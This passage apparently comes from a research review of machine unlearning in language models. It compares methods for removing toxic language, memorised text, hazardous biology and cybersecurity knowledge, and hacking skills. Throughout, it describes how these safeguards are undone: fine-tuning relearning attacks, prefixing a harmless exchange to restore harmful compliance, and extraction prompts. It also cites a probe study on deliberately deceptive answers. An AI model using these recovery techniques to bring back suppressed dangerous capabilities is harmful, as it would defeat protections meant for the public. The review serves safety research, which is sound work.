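| Model | Harmful compliance | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
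| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

Qwen's compliance with harmful requests fell by more than four fifths, and the model still answered every benign request. But its WMDP score hardly changed, so it could still recognise nearly as many correct answers as before. Only Granite's WMDP score fell substantially, and its MMLU score fell even more.

SmolLM3 almost never refused hazardous requests before unlearning, and unlearning did not change that. Ronchetti suggests that the training makes technical answers less likely, so a model that already tends to refuse will refuse more often, but a model without that tendency won't. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusal and doesn't erase the facts.

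The measure records whether the model agrees to help, not whether the help would work, so it can't distinguish refusal from inability. The perfect score on benign requests has the same weakness, since a model that answered all of them badly would also get 100%.

In a further experiment on Qwen, Ronchetti restored some of the compliance by placing one harmless question and answer before each hazardous request. Compliance rose from 1.5% to 15.8% in the unlearned model, and from 17.9% to 37.4% in the original. The original's starting figure was 22.5% in the main experiment, so the measurements vary somewhat between runs. The same training without the protective projection lowered direct compliance to 4.2%, so the projection doesn't account for most of the reduction.

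The WMDP score did not recover in a relearning test of 100 fine-tuning steps. This is weak evidence that the unsafe skills were removed, because unlearning had lowered the score by only about one point, which left almost nothing to recover.

### What matched pairs would look like for a skill

A developer could turn paired requests into training data for REPO by adding an answer to each. A pair might consist of a request to check that a repair has closed a security flaw and a request to exploit the flaw. Differences in wording would probably be the easiest for a discriminator to find.

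A model with safety training has to recognise a malicious request to refuse it. If the method made the model's hidden states after a malicious request match those after a legitimate one, the model might help with both. The toxicity experiments could not have revealed this problem, because none of the models tested had safety training.

Pairs closer to REPO's original format would share one request and differ only in the answer. The prompt could contain a flawed program, which the forget answer would exploit and the retain answer would repair. Both answers depend on finding the flaw, so the discriminator would mostly distinguish them by whether they exploit or repair it. That suits a developer who wants the model to remain useful for defensive work. But the anchor would also protect the ability to find flaws, and a model that can find flaws and write good code already has much of what an attack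 requires. Training on such pairs might reduce the model's tendency to exploit flaws more than its ability to do so.

The developer could target ability more directly by pairing a successful attempt at a harmful task with a failed attempt at the same task. The two attempts would have the same purpose and differ mainly in competence. An automatic test could label the attempts, because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

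In this version, the two attempts might differ in one decisive line out of hundreds, but REPO gives every token in the successful attempt the forget label. If the record included replies from the system under attack, the discriminator could infer the outcome from those replies and learn nothing about the model's skill. The decisive line might also just be good engineering, so erasing what distinguishes success from failure could make the model worse at legitimate programming. The developer would need plenty of ordinary code in the anchor to prevent that.

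Only pairs that contrast success with failure target the competence to attack, which is the unsafe skill in the full sense. That competence is also the part hardest to separate from abilities a developer wants to keep.

### A released model with less training on attacks

The best evidence on how far hacking skill depends on material about hacking comes from a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier's summary of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

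Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed security material from both and kept general coding tasks. It measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A model receives the program and a short hint, has three attempts, and succeeds only if it can run code of its choosing.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. Removing the security material therefore eliminated 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the extra training had added, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain remained, presumably because a model that gets better at coding and at long tasks also gets better at hacking.

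The drop may be more significant than it looks, because the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also makes the difference look smaller. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, success on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

Moonshot may well have met its own aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes that aim as not releasing "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model can meet it without losing its hacking skill, as long as it stays behind the strongest models already available, and Maier reports Moonshot's statement that it does.

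Filtering training data isn't unlearning, but this comparison provides a rough version of a reference model that never saw the forget data, which unlearning research usually lacks. Under the classical definition, perfect unlearning of the security material would turn the 90.5% model into one much like the 81% model, which would still be very capable at hacking. Matching a model trained without certain data is therefore too weak a goal for removing a skill. The developer has to aim for a model that fails at the tasks themselves.

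The reference is imperfect because Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and only its later training data was filtered. Filtering from the beginning might have lowered the score further. Filters also miss some relevant material, such as ordinary discussions of software bugs, which can teach a model something about exploiting them.

Anthropic also tried to hold back this skill while training Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", but the statement doesn't describe a method or give any figures. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi read the model's safety documentation as showing that it was better overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but had about the same cybersecurity ability. A successful effort would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes,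 and there is no normally trained version for comparison.

Anthropic reports that its next model, Opus 4.8, scores somewhat higher than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's cybersecurity tests with safeguards off, and that the two models' scores are comparable with them on. As with Key Space Detection, the safeguards limit what users can get from the model but leave the skill in its weights.

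## Why some targets are harder to separate from what should be kept

A discriminator's accuracy shows how differently a model represents forget text and retain text, but a developer worried about side effects also needs to know how much the model relies on the same directions and weights for both. Researchers call this overlap "entanglement", and it can be high even when the discriminator classifies every example correctly.

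Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. A question the model should still answer has the state (4, −1), and a question it should no longer answer has the state (4, 1). The sign of the second number separates them. But the output head scores each correct answer by multiplying the state by the weights (1, 0), so it uses only the first number, which is the same for both questions. The table shows the scores after three attempts to remove the answer the model should no longer give.

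| Change | Head's weights | Retain score | Forget score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Erase the second number from both states | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Follow the gradient of the forget score downhill | (0.06, −0.24) | 0.47 | 0 |
| Selective edit | (0.5, −2) | 4 | 0 |

As with the memorised telephone number, erasing a number that the head ignores could be enough to defeat a discriminator, but it would change neither score. Here it would also make the two states identical, so no later change to the head could lower one score without lowering the other. Ordinary gradient steps change the weights in proportion to the forget state, (4, 1), which is mostly the shared first number. By the time the forget score reaches zero, the retain score has fallen by 88%.

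The selective edit moves the weights only in a direction that does not change the retain score. Separability makes such an edit possible, but the result is fragile. Deleting the second number would restore half of the forget score. The edit would also lower the score from 4 to 1 on a harmless question with the state (4, 0.5) that nobody had thought to put in the retain set.

Something similar happens in real models. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a post by the developers of the MUDMAN unlearning method, describes training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France. The model also forgot that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The effect barely carried over to languages with other alphabets, so the developers suspect that the model was mostly losing its understanding of the English word "capital". The forgetting spread to Italy even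 though a probe would easily tell a question about France from one about Italy.

### What a probe reads and what a model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can decode from a model with what affects the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and examined a linear probe that detects truth in its hidden states. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many simpler features, and ranked the features first by their alignment with the probe and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

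They then removed features from the hidden state. Removing those that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features important only to the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. So the two kinds of feature differ, but perhaps less than the first figures suggest.

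An older method, *Amnesic Probing* (2020), also tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from a representation and measuring the effect on the model's main task. REPO does something similar during training, but its discriminator cannot favour differences that the model uses over those that can only be read from the representation.

### Training models with different amounts of entanglement

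If entanglement makes unlearning harder, the same unlearning method should do more damage in a more entangled model. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared different forget sets and found that those that overlapped more with the retain set were harder to unlearn. It measured overlap by how much the examples in each group spread out relative to the distance between the two groups. But forget sets also differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test would keep the data the same and change only the model.

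Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of the network for one topic during pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Beyond Data Filtering* as an alternative to removing dangerous material from training data. In their main experiment, they trained a model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology.

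Biology articles update only the reserved part of the model, because training discards their gradients for all other weights. A random tenth of the other articles are processed with the reserved part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All remaining articles train the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology.

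SGTM also works when some of the text to be forgotten is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues tested this with stories in English and Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on under one million tokens of Spanish. Once training has begun to store a topic in the reserved part, further text on that topic mostly updates the same weights. The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to its normal level in biology, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. SGTM needed about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

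Masking gradients doesn't always work this well. Ghosal and colleagues tried a stricter version on repeated stories, in which repeated text updated a reserved set of neurons and all other text updated the rest. The model learned more slowly, and removing the reserved neurons harmed it more as training went on, because the remaining neurons had come to depend on them. SGTM probably avoids much of this problem by regularly training with the reserved part switched off. Biology may also be easier to separate because it is a broad topic, whereas a single story shares most of its language with other stories.

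### The controlled experiment

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used SGTM for a different purpose: to produce models that differed in how far their knowledge of biology was mixed with everything else. They trained six models with 254 million weights on the same Wikipedia text. One had ordinary training throughout, and the others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it. They left the reserved part in place afterwards, so all six models still knew biology.

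To check this, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over each of 1,024 test passages per group and compared the resulting clouds of points. They used three measures:

- the Variance Entanglement Score, which is the ratio of spread to separation from the 2024 study of forget sets;
- maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of the two clouds after a transformation that also captures differences in shape;
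- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over many random directions.

On all three, biology moved further from the other topics as the share of SGTM training grew, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. Two groups that SGTM had treated alike also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

They then ran three unlearning methods on every model: RMU, Weighted Gradient Ascent and Weight Divergence Regularization. Weighted Gradient Ascent lowers the probability of biology text, starting with the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while training on retain text. Weight Divergence Regularization trains only on retain text and pushes the weights far from their starting values. The table compares the damage to retained topics when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which makes a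 typical biology token about a third less probable.

| Method | Damage in the most entangled model, compared with the most separated ones |
|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | about 4 times as much |
| RMU | about 4 times as much |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges |

RMU did very little damage in any of the models, so its fourfold difference is between two very small numbers. There was also an exception to the pattern with RMU, as the model that had only 20% SGTM training did about as well as the most separated ones.

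The harder test covered medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which none of the methods tried to protect. With Weighted Gradient Ascent, the most entangled model again suffered about four times as much damage. Weight Divergence Regularization gave the same ordering, but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear ordering.

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement itself causes collateral damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training procedure may have changed other properties. An obvious candidate is where biology knowledge is stored, since SGTM is designed to concentrate it in a few weights, and a method may do less damage simply because it has fewer weights to change. The experiment also trained only one model at each level, used models that were tiny by current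 standards, and did not test whether the biology knowledge came back after fine-tuning.

The three measures also measure separation, so they are closer to what a discriminator detects than to a count of shared weights. But a discriminator's accuracy would probably not have shown the difference between these models. Biology articles use distinctive words, so a good classifier could presumably recognise them in all six models. The groups were further apart in some models than in others, and this changed the damage by up to a factor of four.

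It isn't clear whether REPO would benefit in the same way, because it pulls forget states towards retain states and the other three methods don't. A greater distance between the two might help by leaving fewer shared directions to disturb, but REPO would also have to move the forget states further.

### Edits that avoid shared directions

A developer with an existing model can't go back and train it with SGTM, but can restrict which changes unlearning makes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, work out when a small change is harmless. For a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights, the loss $L_r$ on retain text changes by approximately

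$$\Delta L_r \approx \langle \nabla L_r,\ \Delta\theta\rangle$$

This is zero for every retain example only if the change is at right angles to all of their gradients. The method, which measures angles in a way that accounts for the optimiser, removes the part of each unlearning step that fails this condition, as the selective edit did in the two-number example. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) studies the stability of training and reaches a compatible result, that forgetting damages what the model should keep when forget and retain examples affect the weights in similar ways.

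The guarantee covers only small steps and the retain examples the developer has sampled. The benefit varied a lot by target. On TOFU's fictional authors, adding the projection to an existing method improved one measure of forgetting by up to 62%. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy by only 0.36%. Fictional authors added by fine-tuning may be easier to separate than computing knowledge learned throughout training.

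Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a cruder rule in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. They change a weight only if the unlearning gradient and the retain gradient have the same sign, so that each change should help with both goals. Their progress report says that right-angle projection helped but that this stricter rule worked better. They tested it on biology and on writing Python. The retain text for Python was Wikipedia, so that experiment measured whether a model could lose code and keep English, not whether it could lose one kind of programming and keep another.

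In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), two of them from that team, later proposed an explanation for both the damage and the ease of relearning. They analysed the directions along which hidden activity varies most when a model reads forget text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions for hazardous biology also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on retain text. These strong directions corresponded to general words such as "virus" and "the", while weaker ones responded to narrow technical phrases.

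Existing unlearning methods made 33–41% of their measured changes along those 50 directions. An attacker's fine-tuning on forget text made 34% of its changes there. The explanation is that unlearning damages general ability by editing shared directions, and fine-tuning easily reverses unlearning by editing the same ones.

RepSelect therefore weakens the strongest directions before making any change. If $a$ is the activity at one token, $v_i$ the $i$-th strongest direction and $\lambda_i$ its strength, the method replaces $a$ with

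$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the weakest of the $k$ directions, and $k$ is normally 512. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps 5% of its original size. The method scales the gradients coming back from the output in the same way, and makes a single update. About 6% of its changes were along the 50 strongest directions.

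Sondej and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of knowledge and two kinds of behaviour, abusive answers about animals and flattery of the user. After fine-tuning attacks, their method's reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five rival methods. These ratios can be large because the rival's reduction was small. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount, and within that limit some rivals had barely lowered the probability of the biology answers even before the attacks.

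One measurement also seems to conflict with this diagnosis. The paper reports that the ratio of forget to retain variation is highest in the strongest directions, at about 4, and falls to about 1.4 in the weakest. Taken at face value, this means the strongest directions are more specific to the forget text, even though they also carry a lot of retain variation. The attack results support the method better than this statistic does.

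If REPO's discriminator had to tell virology papers from Wikipedia, it would probably rely on the broad directions that RepSelect avoids. A developer could use closely matched pairs, and could also apply one of these restrictions to REPO's reversed gradient. The restrictions work with almost any gradient-based method, but nobody seems to have tried them with REPO.

### When connections help and when they don't

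Entanglement can also mean connections *within* the material to be forgotten. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) drew a network linking people, places and events that appear together in the Harry Potter novels, and another for US senators. They scored each of 2,400 prompts by how prominent and well connected its names were, then compared the scores with how often four models answered correctly.

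Before unlearning, models did better on prompts with higher scores, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After retraining the models to give generic answers, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, the correlations were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other forget examples, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly.

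That account is plausible, but some of their other results don't fit the reversal. In a follow-up experiment, they picked high- and low-scoring prompts, and the high-scoring ones still got more correct answers after gradient ascent (37% versus 13%). Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores, and they got more correct answers than plain questions in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues also changed scores by adding or removing names, which gives the model more or fewer clues.

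These findings don't contradict the Wikipedia experiment, because the network describes the source text, not the model's hidden states. But they make it risky to assume that more entanglement always means less forgetting. If a method changes the shared weights directly, more entanglement may mean both more forgetting and more damage.

### Comparing the targets

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that recitation of memorised text is hard to prevent because it is entangled with general language modelling. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) traces much of the recitation in one model to a single attention head near the bottom of the network. That head was most active at distinctive words such as "Washington" and much less active at neighbouring words such as "of".

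The rows of the table run from the target that looks easiest to separate from wanted abilities to the one that looks hardest.

| Target | Contrast available | Layers and tokens | Overlap with wanted abilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted or unusual strings | Strong, because the text looks unlike anything else | All tokens of the string; no settled pattern of layers | Little | Good for removal in small models, but not with REPO |
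| Toxic language | Two continuations of one prompt | Mostly later layers and offensive words | Little for crude insults, more for abuse that depends on context | Direct tests of REPO in three small models |
| Memorised natural text | Real endings against altered or unseen ones | Lower layers, perhaps with later ones completing the words; names and other distinctive tokens | Knowledge of language and subject | Tests of other methods, with conflicting results on location |
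| Hazardous facts | Poor in the standard data, because topic and style differ | Early layers at the subject, middle to late layers just before the answer | Neighbouring science and computing | Many tests of other methods, mostly multiple-choice |
| Unsafe skills | Harmful against legitimate requests, or success against failure | Unknown, and probably spread over many steps | Most of the skill | Harmless substitutes, refusal rates and one filtered model |

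The entry on layers for toxicity is less certain than it looks. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found that all three hidden-state methods they tested, including RMU, mainly changed later layers. The depth may therefore depend as much on the type of method as on where the model represents toxicity.

Only one step in this order comes from a direct comparison. Ghosal and colleagues tested the same model design and removal methods on planted strings and natural stories, and found the stories harder to remove without damage. The rest of the order is an inference from studies that used different models, methods and measures of success.

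Toxic language ranks second because crude insults are rarely needed for anything else, though some evidence suggests it should not rank ahead of hazardous facts. With RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of correct biology answers was still only 0.033 after the fine-tuning attack, but the probability of abusive answers about animals rose from 0.128 to 0.178, not far below its level without unlearning. The MUDMAN developers also expect general tendencies to be harder to separate from useful abilities than facts are. The second-place ranking therefore applies to offensive wording, and a disposition such as flattery or cruelty could rank much lower.

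Memorised text is easier to separate than hazardous facts only if the goal is to stop word-for-word recitation, because the model needs the exact wording for very little else. If the developer also wants to remove the passage's content, the order could easily reverse. Legitimate biology uses many of the same facts as hazardous work, so even a perfect edit would make the model less useful to a virologist. The choice of forget examples also matters. *Learning What to Forget* ranks them by how unlike the retain text they are, and reaches a given level of forgetting with fewer of them. For hazardous facts, that ranking would favour the most distinctive documents and leave out the ones closest to ordinary science, where it is difficult to decide what to remove.

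Skills rank as the hardest targets to separate, although the evidence on them is the thinnest. The strongest reason for this ranking is that Moonshot's filtered model kept most of its improvement at hacking. If that improvement came from general programming ability, a discriminator may be able to isolate only a small part that is specific to hacking, because the rest consists of skills that every programmer wants the model to have.

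## Evidence that would show removal

The ranking of targets is based mostly on studies that used different models and different measures of success. A single experiment could apply the same tests to every target, but the result would still depend on how well those tests detect removal.

### What the usual tests can show

A low score on questions about the forget set shows that the model doesn't give the answer when asked in that particular way. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried three ways of recovering answers after five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and recovered many of them. On most of the models, recovery was higher for questions that chain several facts together than for direct questions.

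Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows, because a model can beat 25% without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Three language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. Some apparent recovery of knowledge may therefore be recovery of the ability to guess. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which fine-tuning had raised an unlearned model's accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest.

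Newly trained probes at every layer test whether the hidden states still contain the information. They are a better check than REPO's own discriminator because adversarial training often leaves distinctions that a new classifier can find. A successful probe shows that the information is still there, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that it is gone. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) points out that probes get low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, yet carefully written prompts can still extract answers from them. One likely reason is that a fact stored in the weights appears in the hidden states only when the text triggers its recall. If unlearning blocks an early step of recall, the later states won't contain the fact even though the weights still do.

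A relearning test can detect knowledge left in the weights, but fine-tuning on the forgotten facts can also teach them again. Whether recovery after 50 updates is fast depends on how many updates a model that never learned the facts would need. Fine-tuning on unrelated text avoids this problem because the text doesn't contain the answers. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that, in small networks that researchers can interpret fully, unrelated fine-tuning mostly reversed the weight changes made by unlearning. But a model can pass this test and still contain much of the knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge forgotten through its method did not resurface after fine-tuning on retain data, but that data may have provided little training signal to undo the suppression.

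### The held-out facts test

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the answer to a question had been different. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Suppose it had begun in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two dates the model had learned. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

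$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so researchers estimate it with an experiment. They collect facts that a model can't infer from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and divide them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$.

Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if training on $T$ lets the model answer questions about $V$, the answers must still have been in its weights and unlearning had only hidden them. The test can detect this because most methods probably suppress all the forgotten facts in much the same way, so undoing the suppression for $T$ also undoes it for $V$.

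Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and five groups of 157 facts, four for fine-tuning and one for testing. Three of the four datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping or skill-based questions. The fourth paired invented people with random birth years, so the researchers first had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning.

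They tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retain text, and training on wrong answers. The main comparison included only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on what they should retain. The measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after fine-tuning on } T}$$

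For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. That slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the ratio includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores leaves about 32 of 40 points, or 80% of the original knowledge. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%, fine-tuning brought back much of the accuracy on event dates. The representation noising method of Rosati and colleagues also failed. After searching a wider range of fine-tuning settings, Deeb and Roger got as much accuracy from the defended model as from the original.

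On the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but gradient ascent and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on $V$ after fine-tuning on $T$. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, these two methods had removed almost everything this test can detect, although both had failed on pretraining facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores information superficially, and warn that tests on inserted facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. They tried only one such dataset, but the warning matters for TOFU because models also learn about its fictional authors through fine-tuning.

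A model might hide each fact separately, so that fine-tuning on some facts would not recover the others. To check whether fine-tuning can detect this, researchers taught a model birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers. They then froze those layers and trained the upper half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The unlearned birthdays were therefore still stored in the lower layers, and the model had to hide them while answering questions about other people's birthdays. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest from 35% to 83%. Fine-tuning can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, but it could still miss facts that a method had hidden in many different parts of the network.

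### How later methods have done

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) divided WMDP questions into groups A, B and C. They first unlearned A while protecting B and C, then A and B while protecting C, and finally all three. They hoped that each stage would create a separate barrier, making the places where the knowledge was hidden less connected.

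The layered version of RMU limited relearning in only one direction. On Zephyr-7B, fine-tuning on group C raised accuracy on group A to 43% after ordinary RMU but only to 26% after the layered version. Fine-tuning on A, however, raised accuracy on C to 50% with the layered version, compared with 45% for ordinary RMU. When the fine-tuning on C used documents instead of questions, accuracy on A after the layered version rose to 36%. A developer who tested only fine-tuning on questions from C could therefore have reported near-perfect removal.

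The best results so far come from edits that avoid the directions forget text shares with other text, as RepSelect does. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on 80% of the forgotten facts and testing on the other 20%. Its strongest combination starts from MLP Breaking, a right-angle method, and removes the dominant shared directions from both the loss and, using the CIR method, the gradients. The last column below is the final score divided by the original score, after subtracting 25 points from each for guessing.

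| Facts and method | Original | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on other facts | Share of knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 64% |
| WMDP biology, combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |
| Event dates, RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 91% |
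| Event dates, combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 14% |

The combination also did far less damage than RMU. When used to remove biology knowledge, it lowered MMLU only from 65.1% to 64.5%, while RMU lowered it to 45.5%. MMLU has fallen much less under RMU in other studies, so this version was probably poorly tuned, but it also left much more of the targeted knowledge in place than the combination did. Unlearning after pretraining can therefore come close to passing the held-out facts test. Both methods act on internal representations, so acting on representations is not enough by itself.

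Many studies report the rise in accuracy during fine-tuning instead of the final score. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) defines recovery this way, which can favour a method that forgot little to begin with. On the cybersecurity questions, RMU with both additions rose by 11.6 points, to 43.3%. MLP Breaking with only the CIR addition rose by 17.0 points but reached only 37.2%, so it had less remaining knowledge despite the larger rise.

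When testing RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues also kept the attacker's examples separate from the test examples and recorded the worst result over ten passes of fine-tuning. They avoided inserted facts because of Deeb and Roger's warning. None of these tests included a model trained against a discriminator, so REPO's result on held-out facts is unknown.

### A model that never saw the material

A relearning curve is much easier to interpret next to the curve of a model that never had the knowledge. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this comparison for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are small models of links between named things, by giving the same fine-tuning to the unlearned model and to one retrained without the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a retrained model on TOFU, and finds that its own method resists relearning better than gradient ascent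 or NPO but not as well as retraining. The comparison is harder for knowledge from pretraining, because it requires pretraining a second model.

O'Brien and colleagues did this using models with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all of the text, and for the others they filtered out documents likely to contain knowledge related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a long list, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

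Filtering did not noticeably lower general ability. On the 868 biology questions left after removing the easily guessed ones, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered model 34.7%. A model trained without the targeted documents can therefore still score well above the 25% expected from guessing. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored about as well as chance.

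They then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology forget texts, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 updates. The filtered models resisted this training much better than unfiltered models protected with circuit breakers. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A successful unlearning method should make the unfiltered model behave like the filtered one in both tests. The comparison is not exact, because a filter misses some relevant documents and removes many harmless ones.

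An open-book test adds something that relearning tests can't. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, because a model that lacks a fact can still read. Models with circuit breakers often failed even then. A developer may welcome that extra protection, but it is a sign of suppression and not of ignorance. (No defence in the study withstood a combination of fine-tuning and the open-book format.)

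The yardstick seems less useful for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also tested how readily two models of 1.7 billion weights from an earlier project complied with harmful requests. One had been trained without text that a filter marked as toxic or harmful. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from relatively few documents, but not for tendencies that need little knowledge. If so, a model trained without any insults might learn to write them after a few examples. The toxicity that returned after REPO could then be either newly learned or only hidden by REPO, and the relearning test can't distinguish the two.

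Fine-tuning length also varies widely between studies. The figures in the second and third rows come from O'Brien and colleagues' survey of the largest attacks in each paper.

| Study | Target | Different examples | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues | Toxicity | 10 | At most 30 |
| Deeb and Roger | Facts | 628 | 1,570 |
| Qian and colleagues | Facts | 735 | 1,470 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology documents | 80,000 | 10,000 |

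O'Brien and colleagues showed their models about 160,000 examples, counting repeats, which is more than 5,000 times as many as in REPO's main test. They still describe their budget as not very large in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 updates can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the tighter limit, since WMDP's texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

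### An experiment across all the targets

The main model could be Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open-weight model that Sondej and colleagues used for RepSelect. The experiment should start from a version without safety training, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. It would apply REPO to each target separately and compare it with NPO, which acts on outputs, and RMU. The combination that did best on held-out facts would be a useful third baseline, because beating only NPO and RMU is no longer impressive.

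| Target | Contrasting pairs | Success measure | Neighbouring ability to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Toxic and benign continuations of one prompt, sampled in the same way | Human ratings after neutral and hostile prompts | Recognising and discussing abuse |
| Memorised text | Passages the model recites, and equally predictable passages it never saw | Extraction rate: how often it reproduces the next 50 tokens from the opening | The passage's style, and its facts in other words |
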